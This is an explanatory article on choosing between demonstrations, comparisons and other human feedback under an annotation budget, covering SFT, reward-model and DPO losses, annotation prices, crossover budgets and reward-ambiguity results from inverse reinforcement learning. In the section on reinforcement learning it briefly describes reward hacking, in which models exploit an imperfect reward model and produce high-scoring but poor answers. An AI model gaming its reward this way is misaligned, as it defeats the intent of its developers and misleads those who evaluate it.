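# How the Best Kind of Human Feedback Depends on the Annotation Budget

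## The kinds of feedback and how a budget is counted

Human feedback, in machine learning, is information that people supply about how an AI system should behave. Developers use it mainly after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large set of documents. A pretrained model writes fluently, but it may respond to a question with another question, or with text that only resembles an answer. To fix this, developers pay people, called annotators, to write good answers or to judge and correct the model's, then train the model further on the results. They do much the same for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

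A team with a fixed annotation budget has to decide what kind of feedback to buy. With $100,000, it could buy several thousand carefully written answers, a larger number of judgments on answers the model wrote, or a mix of the two. Some theory and experiments suggest that the best kind of feedback at a small budget is not the best at a large one. Testing this requires defining what each kind of feedback contributes to training and what counts as an equal amount of two different kinds.

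### One prompt, five kinds of feedback

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and the model gives answer A: "The cold air in a fridge dries the bread out, so it goes stale." The answer sounds right but is mostly wrong. Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises, which happens fastest a little above freezing.

In a *demonstration*, a person produces an example of the desired behaviour from scratch. Here the annotator ignores answer A and writes a new reply that covers starch, crystals and the effect of temperature, and advises keeping bread on the counter or freezing it.

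For a *comparison*, the model must also produce a second answer, B: "Starch in bread hardens into crystals, and it does so quickest at fridge temperature." The annotator records that B is better. Many interfaces also ask how much better. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes scales of five or eight points running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though he adds that developers often reduce the result to a win or loss before training. The preferred answer can still be wrong. If both answers had given dry air as the cause, the annotator would still have picked one, and the comparison would have carried no information about starch.

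A *rating* is a score for a single output on a fixed scale. For example, the annotator sees only answer A and gives it 2 out of 5.

A *critique* is a written comment on what is good or bad in the output: "It's right that the fridge is a poor place for bread, but the reason is wrong. Mention starch, and tell the reader where to keep the loaf." An *edit* is the annotator's changed version of the output: "The starch in bread recrystallises faster in the cold, so it goes stale." This edit keeps the model's sentence structure and replaces the faulty cause.

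The five kinds of feedback differ a good deal in how much work they require from the annotator. Lambert gives the usual argument for comparisons, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a comparison gives only a single mark, rather than the paragraph an annotator writes for a demonstration.

### From annotation to training signal

Developers train on demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives to the written answer. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

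$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the annotator's answer and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, $\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A demonstration of a hundred tokens is in effect a hundred small exercises in predicting the next one. None of them concerns an answer that the annotator would have disliked.

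Comparisons contain no text to imitate, so they need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The chance that $y_w$ is preferred is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if its score is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this chance, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

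A *reward model* is a model that learns such scores from feedback. Harrison Lee and colleagues, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), give the standard loss for training one on comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big],$$

where $\Delta_\phi$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives the winner minus the score it gives the loser. The loss falls as the model scores the winners further above the losers. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lee and colleagues maximise

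$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-\beta)\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)\big].$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its state after SFT, and $\beta$ (0.05 in their runs) sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it can produce answers that score well but read badly, which is called reward hacking. Summaries from their trained models often ended in stray full stops and other symbols, which they tentatively attribute to reward hacking.

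*Preference fine-tuning* trains the language model directly on comparisons and does without the separate reward model. Its best-known form is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) use in *Balancing the Budget*. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

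Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is a ratio: the answer's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ in place of the learned score. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

Ratings allow a simpler treatment, because the annotator has already supplied a number $s$. A developer can fit the reward model to it by regression, most simply by squared error:

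$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)}\big[(r_\phi(x,y) - s)^2\big].$$

The result is again a reward model, which is used for reinforcement learning as before. Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models of both types for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Regression sets the level of the score, but it requires one annotator's 2 to mean roughly the same as another's. Ratings can also serve as comparisons. Lambert describes pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

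Critiques and edits have no standard loss of their own, so developers mostly convert them into demonstrations or comparisons. An edited text can serve as a demonstration, and pairing it with the original gives a comparison with a known winner. Critiques need a further step, in which a model revises the text in response. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons. The original model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each before-and-after pair became a comparison for preference fine-tuning. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead used human-written feedback and edits to train one model to criticise answers and another to revise them, and ran both after the answering model on each incoming prompt.

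### Labels, money and hours

An annotation budget can be measured in labels, money or working hours. Researchers mostly count labels. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that AI companies rarely disclose what they pay for human annotation, and that the price of machine annotation changes constantly, which would put results stated in money out of date. Counting labels assumes, as they acknowledge, that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same.

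Dropping the assumption can change which kind of feedback is better. Let $f_D(n)$ and $f_C(n)$ be the quality of a model after training on $n$ demonstrations or $n$ comparisons, and let $c_D$ and $c_C$ be the price of one of each. A ranking by label compares $f_D(n)$ with $f_C(n)$, while a ranking by dollar compares $f_D(B/c_D)$ with $f_C(B/c_C)$ for a budget $B$. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations improve a test score by six points, 1,000 comparisons by four, and 3,000 comparisons by eight. Demonstrations are then better by label. But if a demonstration costs $12 and a comparison $4, then $12,000 buys either 1,000 demonstrations or 3,000 comparisons, so comparisons are better by dollar. The budget at which the ranking reverses, if there is one, also changes.

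It is not obvious what counts as one label. In the work of CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers. Also marking passages and giving reasons raised the time by only 9%, to 455 seconds, presumably because annotators had to read the answers carefully either way. A comparison alone yields one pair of answers for training, while the richer procedure can yield about 10.4, the original comparison plus one pair for each disliked passage. That is more than nine times as many pairs per hour, but CH-Wang and colleagues warn against just counting pairs, since ten small revisions of the same two answers may not be worth ten independent judgements. The opposite problem arises when several people judge one item. *HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on training with machine-made preference labels, gives the price of human labelling for comparison as ¥6.3 per pair,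 with three annotators judging each pair, which could be counted as one label or three.

Counting the budget in hours avoids some of this. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, reports that a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. A hundred hours would therefore have produced 400 demonstrations or 600 comparisons, a much smaller gap than if comparisons were quick verdicts. The comparisons were slow because the full procedure required annotators to rate the trustworthiness of the references and check whether each claim had support. Training used only the final overall verdict, with "much better" and "better" merged.

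To convert annotation hours into money, you need the hourly rate and the number of people who label each item. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang et al., 2023) gives an example in which annotators were paid $15 an hour and labelled 82 tweets an hour. Two annotators labelled each tweet, so one finished label cost $15 ÷ 82 × 2, or about $0.37.

Such sums leave out waste, which seems to affect preference data more than demonstrations. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 over six weeks and says buyers are likely to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. He also argues that comparisons work best on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a batch that arrives late can be out of date. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they don't depend on any model's output.

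### What annotation costs

Few prices are published, and those that are need to be traced to their sources. For their experiments on dividing a budget, Raghavendra and colleagues priced a human-written example at $0.50 to $1.00 and a human comparison at $0.67. Data that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated for them in February 2025 cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference. These machine prices are their own costs for school mathematics problems, while the two human prices come from other sources and are not quite what they appear to be.

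The $0.50 to $1.00 figure originally comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021), which cites personal communication with the creators of three datasets for prices of about $0.50 per example for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. All three datasets are for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the price covers writing and checking one short example. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) puts the minimum time to write such an example at one minute, compared with 15 minutes for a WebGPT demonstration. A price of $1.00 is therefore almost certainly far too low for a written answer to a chat prompt.

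The $0.67 is an estimate by Lee and colleagues, although Raghavendra and colleagues present it as a cost incurred. Lee and colleagues took Google Cloud's 2023 list price for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, and scaled it to the 304 words of an average Reddit post with two candidate summaries. They say the figure excludes annotator training and any premium for experts. They estimated the cost of a comparison by GPT-4 at $0.06, using the same method.

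Raghavendra and colleagues derive a price ratio of demonstrations to comparisons between 2:1 and 1:1 from the two human figures. Dividing the figures gives a range from 1.5:1 down to 0.75:1, and at the low end a demonstration is cheaper than a comparison. Neither range deserves much weight, given where the numbers come from. The WebGPT timings, which at least come from a single project, give 1.5:1 if both jobs pay the same hourly rate.

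Prices in 2026 are higher for people and lower for machines. According to Lambert's textbook, one human preference costs around $1 or more, in some cases above $10 per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent. Hourly pay is easier to find. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with most between $35 and $150. Experts can cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing an October Bloomberg report, says recruiters offer up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Rates vary just as widely within a field. For law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists an advertised median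 of $300 on one platform and $24 on another.

These figures are wages, and the AI developer pays more. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that payments to contractors make up 60 to 70% of the gross revenue of Mercor, a large recruiter of such experts. At that share, an hour of work that pays $50 costs the developer between $71 and $83. With WebGPT's timings, a demonstration would then cost roughly $18 to $21 and a comparison $12 to $14. If an attorney paid $400 an hour did the work, a demonstration would cost about $143 to $167 and a comparison $95 to $111. A demonstration costs 1.5 times as much as a comparison as long as the same people do both jobs, but 12 times as much if a team hires attorneys to write answers and generalists to compare them.

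## When one kind of feedback overtakes another

The first hundred labels of any kind usually improve a model more than the next hundred. Kinds of feedback differ in how quickly they improve the model at first and in how good it can eventually get. The kind that improves the model faster at first may produce a worse final model, and a formula with two terms is enough to show when another kind overtakes it.

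### A two-term model of error

Suppose a team spends its whole budget $B$ on one kind of feedback, $f$, at a price of $c_f$ per label. Let the error of the trained model be

$$e_f(B) = b_f + \frac{a_f\,c_f}{B}.$$

The budget buys $n = B/c_f$ labels, so the second term is $a_f/n$, which shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. The other term, $b_f$, is the error that would remain even with unlimited labels. Getting within 0.01 of this floor takes $100\,a_f$ labels, so a larger $a_f$ means that this kind of feedback needs more labels. The price $c_f$ multiplies only $a_f$, so cheaper labels let a model approach its floor on a smaller budget but don't lower the floor. The formula is an illustration, not a fitted law, and the numbers below are made up.

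The crossover is the budget at which two kinds give the same error. Setting $b_1 + a_1c_1/B = b_2 + a_2c_2/B$ and solving for $B$ gives

$$B^* = \frac{a_2c_2 - a_1c_1}{b_1 - b_2}.$$

This is positive only if the kind with the lower floor also has the higher $a\,c$. Otherwise the curves never cross.

Let demonstrations have $a_1 = 2$ and $b_1 = 0.20$, and comparisons $a_2 = 20$ and $b_2 = 0.05$. Demonstrations then need a tenth as many labels but level off at a much higher error. If every label costs one unit, $B^* = (20-2)/(0.20-0.05) = 120$. With 50 units, demonstrations give an error of 0.24 and comparisons 0.45. With 400 units the errors are 0.205 and 0.10. Raising the price of a demonstration, while a comparison still costs one unit, moves the crossover down:

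| Price of a demonstration | Crossover budget | What that budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 demonstrations or 120 comparisons |
| 2 | about 107 | 53 demonstrations or 107 comparisons |
| 5 | about 67 | 13 demonstrations or 67 comparisons |
| 10 | none | comparisons win at every budget |

If a written answer costs 10 times as much as a comparison, $a_1c_1$ and $a_2c_2$ are both 20, and comparisons lead by 0.15 at every budget. WebGPT's timings imply a price ratio of 1.5, which would only move the crossover from 120 to 113. At a ratio of 12, as when attorneys write the answers and generalists compare them, there would be no crossover.

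### Four possible outcomes

In the example at equal prices, the ranking reverses, so a team that found demonstrations better at 50 units would be wrong to keep buying them at 400. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, described the same pattern for two ways of learning from identical labels. Naive Bayes, which models what the examples in each class look like, approached its final error faster. Logistic regression, which models only the chance of each class given the example, had the lower final error. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, found logistic regression better on smaller training sets and decision trees better on larger ones.

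Such reversals are common but not the rule. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of how error changes with training set size, Viering and Loog (2021) count crossings on 7 of Ng and Jordan's 15 datasets and on 15 of Perlich and colleagues' 36. They add that some datasets may be too small to reveal a crossing. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington ran their own experiments and simulations and questioned how reliable Ng and Jordan's two regimes are.

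An early lead can also shrink toward zero without reversing. If both kinds of feedback have a floor of 0.05 and $a$ stays as before, demonstrations lead by $18/B$, which is 0.18 at 100 units, 0.018 at 1,000 and 0.0018 at 10,000. If an experiment's results vary by 0.01 or 0.02 from run to run, the two kinds would appear tied at 1,000 units. The results would look much the same if comparisons had a slightly lower floor, say 0.04. The curves would then cross at 1,800 units, but comparisons would never lead by more than 0.01. A tie at the largest budget tested is therefore weak evidence of a reversal, and a reversal that small would hardly be worth acting on.

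In other cases one kind is better at every budget, because its floor and its $a\,c$ are both lower. Price alone can cause this, as it does when a demonstration costs ten units.

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found all three outcomes in a single set of experiments. They trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, using from 128 labelled examples up to the full data. The classifiers included an encoder, which predicts the label directly from the text, and a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct masked text together with its label. With one-layer networks, every method did little better than chance on small samples, and only the encoder improved as data grew. With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small samples, but the encoder later overtook it. With twelve layers, the diffusion model's early lead over the encoder shrank as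 data grew. The tasks and labels were the same each time, so network size determined which outcome appeared.

The fourth outcome is that a mixture beats either kind alone. The two-term model cannot produce this outcome because it has no term for one kind of label making another more useful. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured it with yes-or-no labels. They assumed that a high-quality label cost $1 and a weak one, generated by a small language model, cost $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and the high-quality ones second, and averaged its accuracy over five tasks. Weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and high-quality labels alone worked best from $1,024. They think this happens because weak labels soon bring the model close to the best accuracy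 those labels can produce, after which extra money is better spent on high-quality ones.

The share of weak labels in such a mixture depends on whether one counts labels or dollars. In a breakdown over three of the tasks, the best mixture at $257 was about 90% weak labels by number, but those labels accounted for only about half the spending. Both grades of label had the same format, so the result shows that a middle range can exist, but not where it would lie for demonstrations and comparisons. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies the range of near-best splits between demonstrations and reinforcement-learning data, and how unequal label prices shift that range.

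### What sets the two terms

The form $b + a/n$ has some basis in theory. Viering and Loog cite a result by Amari and Murata for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss. With many examples, the expected loss behaves as

$$H_0 + \frac{d}{2n},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $H_0$ the lowest possible loss. If no setting of the parameters matches the true distribution, $H_0$ becomes the loss of the closest one, and an effective number of parameters replaces $d$. So $a$ reflects how much the model has to learn, and $b$ what it cannot learn from this kind of data at all. The result is no help in calculating $a$ for a language model, whose raw parameter count runs into the billions.

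The value of $a$ depends partly on how many possibilities a single label rules out. A demonstration implies a preference over every alternative, while a comparison settles one pair. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that this makes demonstrations more efficient per query on tight budgets, although unlimited comparisons constrain an agent's reward function more.

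Annotator noise can raise either term, depending on the loss. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite studies that observed noise in 20 to 40% of preference data. They prove that if verdicts flip at random with probability $\eta$, ordinary DPO settles on distorted preferences even with unlimited data:

$$P_\eta = P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\eta.$$

When a fifth of the verdicts flip, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%. The better answer still wins, but flipping raises $b$ because more comparisons of the same quality will not restore the lost margin.

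*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) removes this bias by correcting the loss for the flip rate $\varepsilon$. The theory assumes $\varepsilon$ is known, but in practice it is tuned by cross-validation. With the bias removed, label noise raises $a$ instead. The upper bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at a flip rate of 30%, matching the noise-free bound takes $(1/0.4)^2 = 6.25$ times as many comparisons. If the actual error followed the bound, $a_2$ in the worked example would rise from 20 to 125, and the crossover at equal prices would move from 120 units to 820.

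Demonstrations have an error floor largely because a model that imitates annotators also copies their mistakes. If a third of annotators blamed dry air for stale bread, a model that had learned perfectly from unlimited demonstrations would blame dry air about a third of the time. Comparisons should have a lower floor, since judging answers is easier than writing them, but they cannot correct a mistake that every candidate answer shares.

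What the learner already knows matters as well. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 language models on translation, summarisation and instruction-following, with between 200 and about 1.6 million examples. The loss fitted

$$b + \frac{k}{n_0 + n^{\beta}},$$

where $n_0$, the "pre-learned data size", stands for what pretraining has already taught the model about the task. A larger $n_0$ means that the model starts closer to its floor. Mallen and Belrose saw something similar when they varied model size: 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. They call this weak evidence.

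If prior knowledge cut both values of $a$ to a tenth, the crossover in the worked example would fall from 120 to 12. Results from small models may therefore overestimate the crossover for large ones. Raghavendra and colleagues, for example, studied only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and assumed no labelled data for the task existed at the start.

### Where the model breaks

The least safe assumption is that error above the floor falls in proportion to $1/n$. Viering and Loog report that a power law with an offset, $b + a\,n^{-\beta}$, often fits well, though they conclude that no universal model exists. For deep networks, the studies they review found values of $\beta$ from 0.07 to 0.7. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $a$, $b$ and the equal prices stay as in the worked example, the crossover moves from 120 units to 14,400. At 0.35 it is about 870,000. If the two kinds of feedback have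 different exponents, their curves can cross twice. The formula is useful for predicting whether a change in price or noise will raise or lower the crossover, but a budget calculated from it could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

It also fails at very small budgets, where it predicts an error above 1 for comparisons in the worked example. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning curves often begin with a slow phase before they follow a power law. Their formula, which allows for this phase, had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the usual power law with the same number of fitted constants. During the slow phase, a kind of feedback can look nearly useless shortly before it starts to help. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) lists more abrupt cases, including long plateaus that end in a sudden drop to almost no error, and power laws whose exponent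 changes at some scale.

Models sometimes get worse with more data. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained standard classifiers on 72 tabular datasets and found that in about 14% of the learning curves, the error either rose significantly at some point or departed from the usual pattern of diminishing returns. In 4.4% of all curves, the error climbed to a peak and then fell. In 7.1%, it ended significantly above an earlier low point, which researchers call dipping. The classifiers were mostly small classical models, so these percentages are weak evidence about language models.

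The cause of dipping may still apply to SFT and DPO. Viering and Loog attribute dipping to using a model that cannot represent the truth and training it to optimise one quantity while measuring another. SFT and DPO both optimise likelihoods, but developers judge the results by the quality of the answers. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) shows that expected performance can worsen with more data even when the learner minimises the loss that the researcher measures.

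Irregular curves are also hard to extrapolate. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves that rose somewhere as for those that only fell. They also tested successive halving, a procedure that trains all the candidates on a little data, drops the worst, and repeats with more data for the rest. Among five learners whose curves rarely crossed, it almost always picked the best or second best. It did so less often among five whose curves crossed frequently, because an early round could drop a learner that would have been the best with more data.

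## What demonstrations and comparisons reveal about a reward

The two-term model shows what happens if error falls faster with one kind of feedback but has a lower floor with another. It doesn't explain why demonstrations and comparisons should differ in this way. Larian and colleagues give the most explicit explanation so far by working out which possible goals each kind of feedback rules out.

The setting is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers a reward function from human feedback and then acts to maximize that reward. The agents move around small grids, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

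### A reward as a set of weights

A reward function assigns a number of points to each action in each situation. Larian and colleagues assume that it is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R_w(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a).$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, such as whether the agent is standing on lava, and $w$ holds one weight per feature. The agent can observe the features but not the weights.

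A *trajectory* $\xi$ is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. Its discounted feature counts are

$$\Phi(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Because the reward is linear, the whole trajectory is worth $w^\top\Phi(\xi)$. If an annotator prefers trajectory $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$, the weights must satisfy

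$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0.$$

This inequality defines a half-space, the set of possible weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The *feasible reward region* is the set of weights that satisfy every inequality so far, which is the intersection of the corresponding half-spaces.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference, so Larian and colleagues consider only weight vectors of length 1 or less. They measure the remaining ambiguity, $G$, by the volume of the feasible region. With two features, the possible weights form a disc, and the feasible region is a wedge of that disc.

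### One demonstration against one comparison

A small grid shows the difference. Its layout is adapted from a six-cell example in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018), but the numbers are invented. The grid has two rows of three cells. The top left cell is the exit, the top middle cell is grey, and the other four are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each step on a white cell earns a reward of $w_w$, each step on the grey cell earns $w_g$, and reaching the exit ends the attempt. Suppose the true values are $w_w = -1$ and $w_g = -4$, with no discounting.

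The direct route from the top right corner uses one white cell and the grey one, for a total reward of $-5$. The route around the bottom uses four white cells, for a total of $-4$, so an annotator asked for a demonstration takes the longer route.

This demonstration passes through four cells. In each one the annotator chooses one move and rejects three, which gives twelve inequalities. Each requires the chosen move to be at least as good as a rejected one, assuming the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. Ten of them turn out to be redundant. The two that matter are

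$$3w_w - w_g \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w_w \ge 0.$$

The first follows because the demonstrated route goes around the grey cell, which takes three more white steps and one fewer grey step. The second follows because the route has no wasted steps, such as walking into a wall, which would have added a white step. Together they imply that the reward for a white step is zero or negative, and that the penalty for a grey step is at least three times that for a white step. The feasible region is now a wedge of about 18 degrees, or 5.1% of the disc.

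A comparison between the same two routes gives only the first inequality and leaves half the disc. That half includes rewards that are positive for standing on white cells, so an agent trained on one of them might never leave. A second comparison, between the longer route and that route with a wasted step added, would give the other inequality. One demonstration therefore gives as much information here as two well-chosen comparisons, or many more randomly chosen ones.

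How much a demonstration reveals also depends on where it starts. From the bottom row, the best route shows only that white steps aren't rewarded and that grey is no better than white. This leaves a 45-degree wedge, or 12.5% of the disc. Brown and Niekum make the same point about their own grid, where a demonstration from the top right corner reveals as much as the complete optimal policy.

Further demonstrations cannot narrow the 18-degree wedge, because the best route from every cell is the same whether the penalty for a grey step is 3.5 times or 100 times the penalty for a white one. Suppose instead that the annotator compares two routes they would never have demonstrated, the direct route, worth $-5$, and the longer route with two wasted steps, worth $-6$. Preferring the direct route implies that the grey penalty is at most five times the white one, which narrows the wedge to about 7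 degrees, or 2% of the disc. Comparisons of longer and less efficient routes would narrow the range further.

### Unlimited feedback

Proposition 1 of Larian and colleagues generalises this. Let $H_{\text{comp}}$ be the region that remains after an annotator has ranked every pair of trajectories, and $H_{\text{demo}}$ the region that remains after the annotator has demonstrated every optimal trajectory. Then

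$$H_{\text{comp}} \subsetneq H_{\text{demo}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(H_{\text{comp}}) < G(H_{\text{demo}}).$$

The proof treats each demonstration as a set of comparisons in which the best trajectory beats every alternative from the same starting point. A complete ranking contains all of these comparisons, so any weights that fit the ranking also fit the demonstrations. The ranking also orders trajectories that fall short of the best, which no demonstration compares directly. Some weights therefore fit all the demonstrations but put two of these trajectories in the wrong order. The ranking excludes those weights, so the region of weights that fit it is smaller.

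In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) had already proved the first half of this, that a complete ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity than the optimal policy does. To show that it leaves strictly less, Larian and colleagues need to assume what they call non-redundancy, which means that at least one true ordering does not already follow from the demonstrations and that the weights violating that ordering fill a positive volume.

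The assumption is necessary because demonstrations can indirectly show which of two poor trajectories is better. In a grid with only white cells, one demonstration shows that each step reduces the total reward. This is enough to rank every route by its length, so comparisons would add no information.

The assumption also rules out some ties. If the penalty for a grey step were exactly three times the penalty for a white one, both routes from the top right corner would be optimal. Demonstrating both would fix the ratio at three, and the wedge would shrink to a line, which has no volume. Brown and Niekum point out that volume is misleading in such cases, since with more features a region of zero volume can still contain many different rewards.

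Propositions 2 and 3 extend the result to corrections, which are the equivalent of edits for an agent, and to emergency stops, in which a person halts the agent partway.

| Feedback | What it ranks | What it never ranks directly |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Any two trajectories | Nothing |
| Demonstration | The best trajectory above others from the same start | Two trajectories that both fall short of the best |
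| Correction | The corrected trajectory above the agent's own, from the same start | Trajectories with different starts |
| Emergency stop | Halting above carrying on | Two separate attempts |

In both cases, unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region, again assuming non-redundancy. For corrections, this also requires at least two possible starting points, because if every attempt began in the same place, unlimited corrections could rank the same pairs as unlimited comparisons.

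The argument about emergency stops relies on a lemma about a single trajectory. A halted agent stays where it is for the rest of the attempt, so halting and carrying on differ only in features that occur along that trajectory. A comparison with another trajectory can involve features that don't occur on the first. But stops on many different trajectories might together cover all the features, so the lemma alone doesn't establish the result.

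Larian and colleagues also drew the regions for one gridworld. With five random queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

### From one query to twenty

To see what happens in between, Larian and colleagues varied the budget in the same two-feature gridworld. They tested 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 queries of each kind, drawing 100 random sets of queries for each setting. They then laid a dense grid of points over the disc of possible weights and calculated the share of points that satisfied every inequality.

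A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, and further demonstrations barely changed it. Comparisons started with a wide wedge that shrank steadily and, from about 15 queries onward, was nearly as narrow as the one left by demonstrations. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger regions.

Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations had the smallest average region at every budget tested, including 20, as the paper states when reporting the volumes. Demonstrations' early lead shrank as the budget grew, but the measurements don't show that "comparisons overtake [demonstrations] as the budget grows", as the paper also claims. The evidence for a reversal is Proposition 1, which concerns unlimited feedback and gives no budget at which the reversal should occur.

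The sweep may simply have stopped too early. A rough calculation for the six-cell grid suggests where a crossover could lie. Suppose each comparison cuts the disc along a random line through the centre, with every direction equally likely. A wrong set of weights at an angle $\theta$ from the true one survives a cut with probability $1 - \theta/180°$. Averaging over all angles, the share of the disc that remains after $n$ comparisons is

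$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^n\,du = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After 15 comparisons, 6.3% of the disc is left, and after 20 comparisons, 4.8% is left. The demonstration from the top right corner left 5.1%, and no further demonstration could reduce that. Comparisons would therefore leave less of the disc than demonstrations from the nineteenth query onward. This is close to where the measured curves converge, but real routes don't produce evenly spread cuts, so the agreement may be partly luck.

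Brown and colleagues estimate more optimistically that each random comparison removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them. Their derivation assumes that the wrong rewards are spread evenly over the possible cuts. This is far from true with two features, because most cuts do not remove weights close to the true ones, and seven comparisons would leave an eighth of the disc. Halving describes the early cuts better when there are many features, because most wrong weights are then nearly perpendicular to the true ones. The sweep did not cover that case.

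### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same matters less here than in the two-term model. In the six-cell grid, the first well-placed demonstration reveals everything that demonstrations can reveal, so comparisons catch up once the budget covers 19 of them, even if a demonstration costs several times as much as a comparison. A higher price raises the smallest budget that can buy a demonstration. If a demonstration costs 12 times as much as a comparison, as it does when attorneys write answers and generalists compare them, demonstrations would lead only on budgets that cover 12 to 18 comparisons.

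Larian and colleagues take their model of feedback from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with $\beta$ times its reward, where $\beta$ represents how reliably the person chooses. Larian and colleagues let $\beta$ go to infinity, which assumes that annotators always choose the better option. Real annotators make mistakes, so establishing the same ordering would take more labels.

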